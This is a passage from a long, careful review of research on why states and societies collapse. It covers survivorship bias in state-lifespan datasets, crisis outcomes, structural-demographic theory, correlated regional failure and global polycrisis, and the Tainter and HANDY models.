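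Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, tested whether such gaps could produce the whole pattern. A state that fell within a few years may have left too few traces for archaeologists to find. Historians may also class a brief regime as an uprising or an interlude, as they might with the eleven-year English Commonwealth. Seshat mostly sampled at 100-year intervals, so it could omit a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates unless someone deliberately added it.

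Wand assumed a constant hazard rate and multiplied it by a chance of discovery that starts near zero for the shortest-lived states and approaches 100% for the longest-lived. This model fits the MOROS data about as well as the rising-risk model, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Its fit to the Seshat data is slightly worse but still reasonable.

A rough calculation shows how much missing records could distort survival rates. With a constant risk and a mean lifespan of 220 years, about 63 of every 100 states survive their first century and 37 do not. If half of those 37 are missing from the historical record, historians will know of about 81 states and conclude that 78% survive their first century. That is about three-quarters of the way from 63% to the 83% in the rising-risk example, even though the risk here does not rise with age.

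Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, who acknowledged a bias against poorly documented regions. But the two explanations fit the data about equally well, so lifespans alone cannot show whether young states are safer or just harder to find when they fail. A better test would use a region and period with records of nearly every short-lived state.

The flat part of the curve is also ambiguous. Fragile states tend to fall first, so states that last 300 years are sturdier on average than those that last 100. If each state also weakened with age, the two effects could cancel out and make the average risk look constant.

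Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why resilience might decline, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart using only the dates when states began and ended. Some separate evidence that societies lose resilience as they age comes from the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they recovered more slowly after each one. Slower recovery is a recognised sign that a system is losing resilience, but four crises in one region are limited evidence of a general pattern.

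Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted a single curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of fourteen empires over time. In their model, the burden of administration grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. They compare this burden to real trends such as the growth of Britain's Colonial Service from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

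The curve's close fit is weak evidence for a law of decline, because all fourteen empires lost most or all of their territory, so the sample could not have contained a counterexample. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some abrupt losses that they considered probable quirks of record-keeping. One of these, the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, was largely real, because Brazil became independent in 1822.

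In Ciliberti's larger sample, by contrast, empires that lasted less than about 300 years typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably beforehand, over roughly the last fifth of their existence. These results suggest that many empires ended without a long territorial decline, although the measure of size is crude because it counts only how many modern countries each empire covered.

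### What counts as the end of a state

MOROS now lists more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp compiled it with an assistant from earlier surveys of empires, Seshat, an encyclopaedia and a database of modern states and wars. It includes only states with lasting institutions that could impose rules on a territory larger than a single city. Where sources disagreed about dates, Kemp entered the earliest and latest credible ones.

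An entry in the dataset ends when experts broadly agree that the state changed fundamentally. The change could be a full collapse of political and economic institutions, Rome's shift from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Many of these events would not count as collapses by Tainter's definition. Kemp writes that separating collapses from mere changes of elite would make the dataset far more useful.

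Until someone does this, the hazard rates give only a loose upper limit on how often such states collapsed. If, for illustration, one termination in ten involved societal collapse, a state with a 37% chance of ending within a century would have less than a 4% chance of collapsing in that time. The true proportion could be much higher or lower, and it might change with a state's age, for example if new dynasties were vulnerable mainly to coups and old ones to invasion.

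Judgements about where one state ends and another begins also change the results. Ciliberti's list treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as a single entity that lasted more than a thousand years, but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. Splitting Rome the way the list splits China would replace one very long lifespan with several shorter ones. Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453, and a researcher could defend either date as the end of the empire.

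Kemp left out 30 polities because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. MOROS therefore omits several of the best-known candidates for collapse, including the Maya, Rapa Nui, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation. It also omits Benin, Kanem-Bornu and Mutapa in Africa, and the Moche and Zapotec in the Americas. Literate states with king lists and court chronicles are over-represented because their dates are more exact, and we do not know whether states without writing lasted as long.

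The endings of these states are not all independent. MOROS uses 1177 BCE as a rough date for the collapse of the Late Bronze Age states, which were neighbours and trading partners. In the thirteenth century CE the Mongols destroyed several states in a few decades, and a Chinese dynasty often ended because its successor had taken over. Simple statistical tests treat each ending as independent. When one shock ends several states at once, 324 states provide less information than 324 independent cases would, and the uncertainty is greater than those tests imply.

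The comparisons still have some value despite these problems. Arbesman, Ciliberti, and Scheffer and colleagues all find that large states typically lasted a few centuries, even though they used different lists. This is good evidence that political systems are impermanent, but we can learn little from it about what happened to the people who lived under them.

### How crises turned out

Researchers from the Seshat project have built a Crisis Database that records what happened during and after periods of turmoil. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, used it to compare 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age. (These are unrelated to Ciliberti's 168 empires.) They found that the consequences varied widely, did not correlate with each other, and combined in largely unpredictable ways, and they concluded that there was no typical crisis.

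*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) gives more detail from an earlier version of the research. The team defined a crisis as a period of high social stress and risk of breakdown, whether or not disaster followed. They found about 250 candidates and dropped those with too little information. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries. About half led to civil war. Only around 5%, or about eight cases, ended in some form of collapse.

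Even this figure may exaggerate the danger, because a crisis that did little harm is less likely to have left a record. But the societies that collapsed most completely may also be missing, if nobody was left to write about them. With so few collapses in the sample, adding or removing three or four would change the percentage considerably.

*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, February 2026), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, sounds much bleaker. They write that the "vast majority" of crises led to mass deaths, broken institutions, civil war or, at worst, the collapse of the whole society. Their chart scores each of the same 168 cases by how many of 15 possible consequences occurred.

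The bleak summary and the finding of unpredictability can both be true, because the brief joins its list of disasters with "or", so a crisis fits the description if it involves any one of them. Suppose each crisis had a 30% chance of each of five disasters, independently. About 83% of crises would then involve at least one disaster, but which ones would vary, and almost no crisis would involve all five. Knowing that a crisis had involved a famine would not help predict whether it had also involved a civil war.

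The brief goes too far when it claims that unchecked inequality and social tension lead to violent unrest, devastating civil war and widespread misery in "almost every instance". If only about half of all crises led to civil war, the claim can hold only if someone checked the tension in the milder cases. It would be circular to count the tension as checked just because a crisis turned out mild.

The brief also uses the word "collapse" loosely. It describes how Egypt's Mamluk rulers responded to floods and plague in the fourteenth century by building monuments instead of relieving hunger, and it says their empire collapsed not long after a sultan's assassination. A new line of Mamluk sultans took power in 1382, but Mamluks continued to rule Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The state therefore survived a period that was catastrophic for many Egyptians.

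### Structural-demographic theory

The policy brief's account of rising inequality comes from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed in the 1980s and Peter Turchin later extended. The theory divides a society into ordinary people, elites and the state, and explains how pressure builds among the three.

The population grows until there is not enough well-paid work or good land for all the workers. Wages and living standards fall, which the theory calls popular immiseration. Landowners and employers benefit from the cheap labour, so the number of rich families increases. These families and their children then compete for a nearly fixed number of offices and honours, which the theory calls elite overproduction. The losers may turn against the government and lead the discontented poor. Meanwhile, wealthy families use their influence to keep taxes low, and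 the state runs short of money just when it needs to pay soldiers or relieve hunger. At that point a famine, a riot or an assassination can set off a rebellion.

Researchers can combine measures of the three pressures into a Political Stress Indicator. The theory predicts that unrest becomes more likely as the indicator rises, but not what form it will take or how severe it will be, so it is mainly a theory of disruption. In 2010 Turchin forecast a wave of crises in rich countries around 2020. This was a notable success, but "crisis" is such a broad term that one correct forecast is modest evidence for the theory.

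The Crisis Database gives less support to Turchin's broader idea that states pass through regular cycles of two or three centuries. FJehn points out that if this were right, polities should usually end in a major crisis, but many did not. Some survived long after severe crises, and others ended after minor ones. Crises in the second half of a polity's life were slightly worse on average, which weakly supports the idea that polities age.

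*CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines why some crises stayed mild, using four societies that came under pressure and carried out reforms: early republican Rome, England from 1819 to 1838, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States from 1914 to 1939.

In Rome the conflict began in 494 BCE, when commoners occupied a hill outside the city to protest against debt, rents and military service. Over the next two centuries the ruling patrician families gave them their own officials, abolished debt bondage, distributed land and, in 287 BCE, gave the commoners' assemblies the power to make law. The patricians had a strong reason to compromise, because Rome was at war in almost every decade and needed the commoners as soldiers. In the United States, some of the richest industrialists eventually supported concessions to workers. The banker J. P. Morgan helped President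 Theodore Roosevelt settle a coal strike in 1902, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. began promoting elected worker representatives after a deadly conflict at Colorado mines.

Hoyer and colleagues infer that reform works best when elites recognise the danger early and accept some losses, and when the state is strong enough to carry it out. They also offer a more pessimistic interpretation. All four societies had recently expanded by conquest, which gave them land and revenue to share out, often at the expense of other peoples. Rome and England also sent large numbers of citizens to colonies.

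The study cannot show which interpretation is right, because the team chose its cases for their mild outcomes. A test would also need examples of rulers who carried out similar reforms and fell anyway. The team also did not calculate the stress indicator for the four societies, so they cannot rule out that the pressure was lower than in places that descended into civil war. They found little sign that the Roman state was short of money.

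Whether a crisis counts as averted also depends on the end date the researcher chooses. The study ends England's crisis in 1838 with the People's Charter, a list of democratic demands. But the Charter launched the Chartist movement, and an armed rising at Newport in Wales followed in 1839. Russia's reforms freed the serfs, but revolution overthrew the monarchy in 1917, and Hoyer and colleagues themselves suggest that Russia may only have delayed its crisis.

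The evidence that peaceful reform was unusual is stronger. FJehn reports that in the earlier version of the 168-case study, reform followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and only 23% of the rest. More severe crises did not lead to more reform, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a bad enough shock will force a society to fix its problems.

### How populations fell and recovered

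Political records contain little information about ordinary people, and for most of human history they do not exist. Archaeologists can instead estimate population by counting radiocarbon dates, as they have on Rapa Nui, assuming that more people leave behind more charcoal, bones and food waste. The method also lets researchers include foragers and other societies that never formed a state.

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers 30,000 years of prehistory. The sample includes 16 locations around the world, according to the news summary *Historical data suggest hard knocks to human societies build long-term resilience* (2024). The team looked for downturns in each record, then examined how little the population shrank in later downturns (its resistance) and how well it recovered.

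Populations that had been through frequent downturns were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. Farming and herding societies were more prone to downturns than others but also more resilient overall. One possible reason is that people who have survived bad years keep larger stores, plant a wider mix of crops or maintain ties with neighbours who can help. Radiocarbon dates cannot show whether this happened.

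Survivorship bias is also a problem. A population has to survive its early downturns to experience many of them, so the populations with the most downturns may have been hardier from the start. Part of the analysis follows the same population through successive downturns, which reduces this bias but does not remove it, because a population that died out has no later downturns to measure. Sampling error and calibration can also create false downturns, as some researchers suspect they did on Rapa Nui.

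Resilience can grow with experience even if states weaken with age, as Scheffer and colleagues claim, because the two studies measure different things. A farming population could become better at surviving bad harvests over a thousand years while several dynasties rose and fell. If so, the end of a state would be a poor guide to how many people died.

### Inequality and *Goliath's Curse*

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on MOROS and Seshat to argue that large states tend to cause their own fall. In Kemp's account, elites use coercion to take control of resources that communities once shared, and inequality grows. Rivals within the elite fight over the proceeds, the public loses faith in the government, and the state becomes too brittle to cope with a drought or invasion it might once have survived. Kemp argues that more democratic societies last longer and that many people were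 healthier outside large states than under them. Kemp also expects a modern collapse to be far worse than past ones.

Parts of this argument have independent support. Skeletons from Italy are taller after Roman rule, which fits the claim that some subjects lived better once an empire had gone. Structural-demographic theory, which Goldstone and Turchin developed separately, describes a similar sequence in which elites grow richer, they compete with each other, and the state weakens. Resilience quotes one calculation from Kemp and colleagues that puts inequality in the late western Roman Empire at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum.

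The most serious objection is that almost every large pre-modern state was very unequal. A historian who looks for greedy elites before a collapse will nearly always find them, but would also find them in the state's most stable century. Old states may also be unequal because they have lasted a long time, whether or not inequality eventually destroys them. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that inequality tends to grow in long periods of peace and that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague has greatly reduced it.

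The databases do not yet contain the information needed to resolve this objection. MOROS contains dates but no measurements of inequality, and Kemp lists the causes and consequences of each termination among the information still to be added. A fair test would compare states of similar age in the same region and check whether the more unequal ones fell sooner. The two halves of the Roman Empire show how difficult this would be. The eastern half was also highly unequal but outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years. Western senators were probably richer than eastern landowners, which may support Kemp, but the East also had a more defensible capital and richer provinces to tax.

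## Whether regional collapses can tell us about a global one

Every collapse in the historical record left most of the world untouched. Anyone who uses such cases to predict a worldwide collapse is arguing by analogy, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many past societies collapsed, often because a drought, war or epidemic struck when they were already weak.
2. Today's global society resembles them in the ways that made them vulnerable.
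3. Its regions are linked closely enough to fail at about the same time.
4. A global collapse is therefore a serious possibility.

Complex societies have collapsed in the past, but only about 5% of the crises in an early version of the Crisis Database ended in collapse.

The claim that a global collapse would resemble regional ones is harder to judge. *How Worlds Collapse*, a volume of case studies, defends it by arguing that many of the mechanisms and basic challenges have been the same throughout history. This is true of some, since elites still compete for power and governments still run out of money. Steel and colleagues think the past can help us understand the future "only to a point".

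The answer also depends on whether we compare the world with one empire or with many separate states, and neither comparison is right. An empire with the constant risk that Arbesman found would have about a 29% chance of ending by 2100, while the chance of 200 states with independent risks all ending by then would be practically zero. But the world has no central government that could fall as an empire's does, and many empires ended without a societal collapse. The risks to the world's states are also not independent.

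### How the modern world differs

Past societies usually had neighbours that escaped the disaster. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) argues that stricken societies could learn and rebuild partly because these neighbours still had substantial resources for repair. Recovery from a global collapse would be harder because nobody outside would be left to send grain, lend money or take in refugees. But neighbours could also be dangerous, as when Arab armies conquered the Sasanian Empire, and after a global collapse there would be no outside power to conquer the whole system.

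Most people in past societies grew their own food, so they could keep farming after a palace fell. Today only about a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, and many farmers depend on bought seed, fuel and fertiliser. A long breakdown in trade and transport would therefore threaten far more people than the end of a Bronze Age court did. But families that ate only what they grew could starve after one or two bad local harvests, and modern food supply makes that kind of local famine less likely.

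Distant regions now share suppliers, banks and, in some places, electricity grids, so a failure in one region can quickly spread to others. Homer-Dixon and colleagues add that technologies and institutions have become more alike. If most countries use the same software or grow the same crop varieties, one flaw or plant disease can affect them all. Of all the differences, this one most increases the chance of simultaneous failure.

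Modern weapons could make any collapse deadlier. In *'Self-termination is most likely'*, an interview about *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp says that violence surges during a collapse as elites try to reassert their dominance. Elites once fought with swords or muskets, but some now have nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons mainly affect how many people would die in a collapse, although a nuclear war could also start one.

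Science, wealth, trade and forecasting all reduce the risk from local shocks. A government that expects a poor harvest can buy grain abroad months before people go hungry, whereas nobody could haul enough grain overland to Hattusa, the Hittite capital. These advantages matter much less if every country needs help at once, because a country can import grain only if another has a surplus.

### A careful comparison from the US Southwest

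Ortman (2026), in *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest*, draws lessons from a past collapse and states how far they apply. The collapse was the last of the four Pueblo crises, when tens of thousands of people left what is now the Four Corners region.

Between about 600 and 1260 CE, the population of one well-studied area of 4,600 km² grew from a few thousand to about 26,000. Families grew their own maize, and as the best land filled up, more of them had to settle where crops would fail in a dry spell. When a drought began in 1275, as many as a third of the people were living on land that could produce no crop in at least five of the next ten years. The most productive land was so crowded that its farmers could not have fed the others, even with a way to transport the food.

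The outer rings of building timbers give the exact year each tree was cut down, so they show how quickly people left. Construction stopped around 1265 in south-east Utah, 1275 in the wetter Montezuma Valley and 1280 on Mesa Verde, which was wetter still. By 1285 the area was probably empty. At least 40 people died in a battle that ended settlement at one village, Castle Rock Pueblo.

Most of the migrants went about 400 km south-east, to the northern Rio Grande valley. Ortman uses the ratio of decorated serving pottery to plain cooking pottery as a rough measure of household income. That ratio did not return to its earlier level until after 1350, several generations after the migration, though violence fell much sooner.

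Some people could have stayed through the drought, because each departure freed good land for those who remained. But everyone left, and nobody returned when the climate improved. Ortman infers that the social consequences of climate change can far exceed its direct impact, and this is the finding most likely to matter today.

Ortman also lists how the settlements differed from modern cities. They held at most a few thousand people, grew nearly all their food within a few kilometres, and had simple technology and no regional government to share out surpluses. Ortman concludes that the relevance of the case is a question for further research and depends on how often other relocations followed the same course.

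The comparison is less convincing where Ortman describes the differences between ancient and modern societies as more a matter of degree than of kind. This is partly because ancient settlements and modern cities show similar statistical relationships between size, density and the division of labour, but two societies could share those patterns and still respond very differently to a failed harvest. The Pueblo migrants also had somewhere to go, so we can learn little from their experience about a collapse that affects every region.

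### Why correlation matters

In a world of ten regions, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) if the failures are independent. If the regions are so closely linked that one cannot fail without the others, the chance is 5%.

The real world is somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if part of each region's 5% risk comes from a shared shock that would bring down all ten.

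| Share of each region's risk that comes from a shared shock | Years in which at least one region fails | How often all ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Once in 10 trillion years |
| 1% | 40% | Once in 2,000 years |
| 10% | 37% | Once in 200 years |
| All of it | 5% | Once in 20 years |

In every row, one region fails every two years on average. Correlation doesn't change that rate, but it makes regions more likely to fail at the same time. If just a hundredth of each region's risk is shared, a global failure, in which all ten regions fail together, is billions of times more likely than if their risks are independent.

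Historical records can help us estimate how often a single state or region fails. They are of very little help in estimating how often all of today's regions would fail together, because past regions were much less closely linked. The states of the Late Bronze Age fell at around the same time, but they were neighbours in the eastern Mediterranean, so their collapse was still regional.

### Correlation within small societies

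Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, studied how correlation affects the stability of 228 indigenous populations in Brazil. They collected about 1,580 population counts made between 1749 and 2023. The median count was 414 people. They used the counts to calculate growth rates over 1,353 periods.

If people's fates were independent, one family's bad luck would tend to cancel out another's good luck, and large populations would be much steadier than small ones. The volatility of growth, measured by its standard deviation, would be proportional to N^(−1/2), where N is the number of people. When fates are correlated, less of the luck cancels out. The variance (the square of the volatility) is then

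(s²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where s² is the variance of one person's contribution to growth and ρ is the correlation between any two people. If ρ is zero, the variance keeps shrinking as the population grows. If ρ stays at some fixed level above zero, the variance never falls below s²ρ, however large the population becomes.

Hamilton and Walker sorted the growth rates into 13 size classes, each starting at twice the population of the last, and found that volatility fell roughly as N^(−1/4), where N is population. In their data, a population 16 times larger was about half as volatile, whereas it would have been a quarter as volatile if people's fates were independent. They calculated that a community of 400 people fluctuates as if it contained only 20 independent people.

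People who share food and land may also share bad harvests, and epidemics can hit many households at once. Under the proposed "cooperation–synchrony paradox", sharing protects each family from everyday misfortune but exposes the whole group to the same large shocks. If this is right, small populations are more fragile than standard models imply. A group that would need 100 members to persist under the usual assumptions might need 10,000.

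The study is limited as evidence about global collapse, mainly because it examined people within small societies rather than links between regions. Hamilton and Walker also define collapse as a population loss from which recovery is unlikely, which leaves out political organisation. They inferred the correlation from the pattern of volatility, and census errors could produce a similar pattern if the percentage error did not shrink as populations grew.

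Hamilton and Walker expect shared crops, markets and institutions to have a similar effect in large societies, but they have not tested this. Even if their fitted line held for 8 billion people, which is far outside the range of their data, it would imply fluctuations of only about 0.1% a year. A global collapse would need a shared shock far larger than the ordinary fluctuations they measured.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

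Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest how such a shock could develop. They argue that three long-term trends make synchronous failure, the breakdown of several systems or regions at the same time, more likely: the economy has grown very large relative to the natural systems it depends on, connections have become faster and denser, and societies have become more alike.

A crisis of this kind begins with stresses that build up slowly, such as debt or the depletion of easily extracted oil. When a system can no longer cope with the stress, it changes abruptly, a process called "long fuse big bang". Several stresses may combine. A government has to control all of them if any one could cause the crisis alone, but only one of them if the crisis requires them all together.

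A failure in one system can spread to connected systems in a risk cascade. Systems that have influenced each other for years may also reach breaking point at about the same time, so that their crises combine.

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) develops the same ideas under a more popular name. It defines a global polycrisis as a set of crises in several worldwide systems that cause or reshape one another and make humanity's future look much worse. It distinguishes slow stresses from the sudden events that trigger a crisis, and describes how crises can be linked. Two systems may share a stress or a trigger, one crisis may set off another, or two may make each other worse. In a pandemic, for example, infections overwhelm hospitals, which are then less able to control the pandemic.

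A polycrisis can occur without a collapse. Lawrence and colleagues accept that a polycrisis could become severe enough to kill 10–25% of humanity, or even everyone, but their definition does not require deaths on that scale. They argued in 2024, when most governments, farms and power stations were working, that the world was already in a polycrisis.

These frameworks help researchers decide what to look for, but they are not yet strong evidence that global failure is becoming more likely. The two teams mostly reason backwards from crises that spread, which creates the same selection bias as studying only societies that collapsed. A fair test would also count the bank failures, droughts and outbreaks that stayed local. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly how today's crises are connected and call for better measurements of the causal links.

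### Three recent global shocks

The financial crisis of 2007–08, COVID-19 and the food and fertiliser price shock of 2022 all spread quickly around the world. They are the closest thing we have to tests of synchronous failure.

Before the financial crisis, banks around the world had bought securities backed by risky American mortgages. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks stopped dealing with each other because they could not tell which were still sound. International trade collapsed, and the economies of every major region began to shrink at the same time.

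Homer-Dixon and colleagues link these events to the price of oil, which rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel in the first half of 2008. They suggest that expensive petrol pushed homeowners with long commutes into default, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. Expensive petrol may have made the crisis worse, but it probably did not start it, because American house prices had been falling since 2006.

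World food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Bad weather, biofuels and costly oil contributed. Several countries then banned food exports, which pushed prices higher. Malnutrition rose for a time in poor countries.

Central banks halted the financial crisis by injecting trillions of dollars, while governments took over failing banks and companies. This worked because the crisis had destroyed credit and confidence but left farms, factories and workers intact. Nobody can produce grain as quickly as central banks can create money, so their success is weak evidence of how the world would cope with a physical shortage.

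COVID-19 directly affected people's ability to work. It filled hospitals and closed factories, and government spending in response contributed to later inflation. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (McLaughlin and Beck, 2025) cites estimates of 18.2 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 and a $16 trillion cost to the United States. The deaths amount to about 0.2% of the world's population. Reaching the 10% threshold for a global decimation would have taken more than 40 times as many deaths.

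Food, water and electricity supplies mostly held up during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the first vaccines were in use within a year of scientists identifying the virus. McLaughlin and Beck note that the toll could arguably have been higher without measures to limit the spread. But the virus killed at most around one in a hundred of the people it infected. If it had killed one in five, power-station workers and lorry drivers might have stayed at home, so the pandemic is weak evidence about how essential services would cope with a much deadlier disease.

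Lawrence and colleagues treat Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed as a common trigger for crises in energy and food. Fertiliser connected the two crises, because manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas. Russia and Ukraine were also major grain exporters, and world food prices reached a record in March 2022.

The damage was worst in countries that were already in trouble. Sri Lanka was short of foreign currency and had hurt its harvests by banning chemical fertiliser in 2021. Protesters drove out the president in July 2022, but parliament elected a successor within about a week. World food prices fell over the following year because farmers elsewhere still had crops to sell and a deal brokered by Turkey and the United Nations let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports.

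All three shocks support the claim that trouble can now spread quickly around the world. They also show that this spread is not enough to cause a collapse. In each case, most of the world's productive capacity survived, and governments and companies could use it to make repairs.

However, three examples cannot show that the system is safe. If each shock had carried a 20% chance of causing global collapse, the world would still have had about a 50% chance of surviving all three. The shocks may also have made the next one harder to absorb, because governments took on a lot of debt responding to them.

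### Whether a modern collapse would be worse

Kemp, in *Goliath's Curse*, expects a collapse of today's global society to last longer and do more harm than any before it. One reason is the danger from weapons. Kemp also argues that people in the past did not rely heavily on states for services and could easily return to farming or foraging, while most people today could not, and no unaffected region would be left to help them.

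These are good reasons to expect more deaths, but they do not establish that the collapse would be irreversible, and only an irreversible collapse would count as an existential catastrophe. According to a library's description of *Goliath's curse*, a future collapse is likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". The publisher's page uses the term "long-lasting", which is a much weaker claim.

Regional collapses are also weak evidence of how likely a global one is. In *Goliath's Curse* (Peace Magazine, 2026), a review of Kemp's book, the sociologist Stephen Harold Riggins reports that Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20–50%. Riggins considers the chapters on the future the book's weakest and suggests that history may be a poor guide to what comes next. Kemp describes today's world as "simply an intensification of the past", though Riggins finds that the book also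 contradicts this. The argument that a modern collapse would be worse than past ones depends on the modern world being different, and the more those differences matter, the less we can infer from past collapses about the probability of a modern one.

Kemp does not regard collapse as inevitable. In an interview with Obermeier (2026), *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, he says that we should prevent every kind of societal collapse and that building communities is better preparation than hoarding beans and guns.

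The main reply to Kemp is that the connections that spread trouble also spread help. Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that a well-connected system can repair local failures faster because supplies can come in from nearby. They also consider the objection that past crises often led to innovation and science and global communication now make societies better at solving problems. They answer that societies often waste such opportunities, and that markets do little about problems like climate change, where everyone benefits from a solution whether or not they help pay for it. They describe the situation as a race between worsening problems and a growing ability to solve them, and do not claim to know the outcome.

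Both sides could be right, because connections between regions can make regional failures rarer but global failure more likely. Suppose trade and aid cut the yearly risk to each of the ten imaginary regions from 5% to 1%, but half of the remaining risk came from shocks that would bring down all ten. At least one region would then fail in about 5% of years instead of 40%, but all ten would fail together about once in 200 years instead of once in ten trillion.

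Whether help arrives also depends on what governments do. In 2008 central banks cooperated to keep credit flowing, while several food exporters restricted grain exports. Exporting grain during a shortage might leave a government's own voters hungry, which sending money abroad rarely does, so cooperation would probably be hardest to sustain in a global food crisis.

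## Theories and simulations of growth and collapse

Earthquakes destroyed the palaces of Minoan Crete several times, and each time people rebuilt them more splendidly. An earthquake alone therefore cannot explain why the Minoans eventually failed to recover. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, makes the same objection to most explanations that rely on a single cause, such as a drought, an invasion or class conflict. These explanations do not show why a society that had survived such troubles before could no longer cope.

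Some researchers look for the causes of collapse in slow processes inside a society, such as the rivalry among elites described by structural-demographic theory. Others study the increasing effort needed to solve problems, or growth beyond what natural resources can support. None of these processes depends on the details of one place, so they might also operate worldwide, although there are no past global collapses to study.

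### Tainter's theory of diminishing returns

Joseph Tainter, whose definition of collapse most researchers start from, treats complexity as a way for societies to solve problems. When raiders threaten a frontier, a state recruits soldiers, then officials to supply them and tax collectors to raise the money for both. States usually add new institutions to the old ones instead of replacing them, so the cost of upkeep grows.

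A society's first solutions tend to take the fewest resources and be the most useful. In an invented example, a kingdom digs three canals, each of which takes 10 units of grain a year to maintain. The first waters the best land and adds 50 units to the harvest, the second adds 20, and the third adds only 8. Each canal increases the harvest, but the third uses more grain than it adds. A society that keeps adding such projects spends most of its resources on maintaining old solutions and has little left for the next drought or invasion. Tainter argues that simplification then becomes worthwhile and collapse becomes likely.

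In this example, though, the kingdom should abandon the third canal and keep the other two. Diminishing returns can explain why a state ought to shrink, but not why it collapses. Perhaps it collapses because officials resist cuts to their posts, or because it cuts its army and loses to a neighbour that did not. Peasants may also have different interests from the kingdom as a whole, since they could be better off without any of the canals if the court takes most of the extra grain.

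There is good evidence that returns fall in particular activities. The economist Ester Boserup argued that a growing population pushes farmers to work their land harder, which produces more food per hectare but less per hour of labour. Tainter extended this to problem-solving in general. Roman gives examples from research. To produce the same number of patent applications, the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers in 1958 as in 1946, and three times the investment. Pharmaceutical research also became about 100 times less efficient between 1950 and 2010. But the United States became much richer over those decades, so falling returns in one activity need not weaken a whole society.

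Rome is the usual historical example of Tainter's theory. Its early conquests brought in so much money that citizens stopped paying taxes, but later wars against Germanic peoples cost more than they brought in. The army and administration kept growing, and emperors put less silver in the coins to pay for them. The theory explains less easily why the eastern half of the empire survived with similar institutions, though Tainter attributes its survival to its simplification in the seventh century.

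Evidence would count against the theory if it showed that a group of societies collapsed while their investments in complexity still brought good returns, or that many societies endured poor returns for centuries without collapsing, simplifying or finding new resources. To look for either pattern, researchers would have to measure returns without knowing how each society ended, and nobody has a good way to measure the return on a priesthood or a frontier garrison. Without such measurements, a historian can argue in a circle by taking the collapse itself as proof that returns had fallen.

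### The HANDY model

HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, is a small mathematical model of a society living off its environment. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted it from equations that biologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. They added a store of wealth and divided people into commoners, who do the work, and elites, who control the wealth. In slightly simplified notation, these four equations give the change in each quantity per year:

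- Commoners: dx₁/dt = βx₁ − α₁x₁
- Elites: dx₂/dt = βx₂ − α₂x₂
- Nature: dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δx₁y
- Wealth: dw/dt = δx₁y − c₁ − c₂

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | Number of commoners and of elites | Start at 100 commoners and few or no elites |
| y | Stock of natural resources, in "eco-dollars" | Starts at 100 |
| w | Stored wealth, in eco-dollars | Starts at 0 |
| β | Births per person per year | 0.03 |
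| α₁, α₂ | Deaths per commoner and per elite per year | 0.01 when well fed, up to 0.07 in famine |
| γ | Regrowth factor for nature | 0.01 |
| λ | Largest stock that nature can reach | 100 |
| δ | Share of nature that each commoner extracts per year | Varies between runs |
| c₁, c₂ | Yearly consumption by all commoners and by all elites | 0.0005 per commoner when stores are ample, and κ times as much per elite |

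The inequality factor κ ranges from 1 to 100. When stored wealth falls below ten years' full consumption, everyone's consumption falls by the same percentage. Commoners go hungry immediately because they were already at subsistence level. If κ is 100, elites do not go hungry until they have lost 99% of their consumption.

The term γy(λ − y) is the amount that nature regrows in a year. A full stock of 100 cannot grow, and a small stock has little to grow from. Regrowth is fastest at half the maximum, where it is 0.01 × 50 × 50 = 25 eco-dollars a year. That is the highest sustainable harvest. If people took a fixed 24 a year from a full stock, it would settle at 60. If they took 26, they would use it up in about 27 years.

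Overshoot means using a resource faster than it renews. In the HANDY model, people do not notice overshoot straight away because they can live on stored wealth while nature declines. The population keeps growing, and by the time the stores run low, it is far larger than the land can support.

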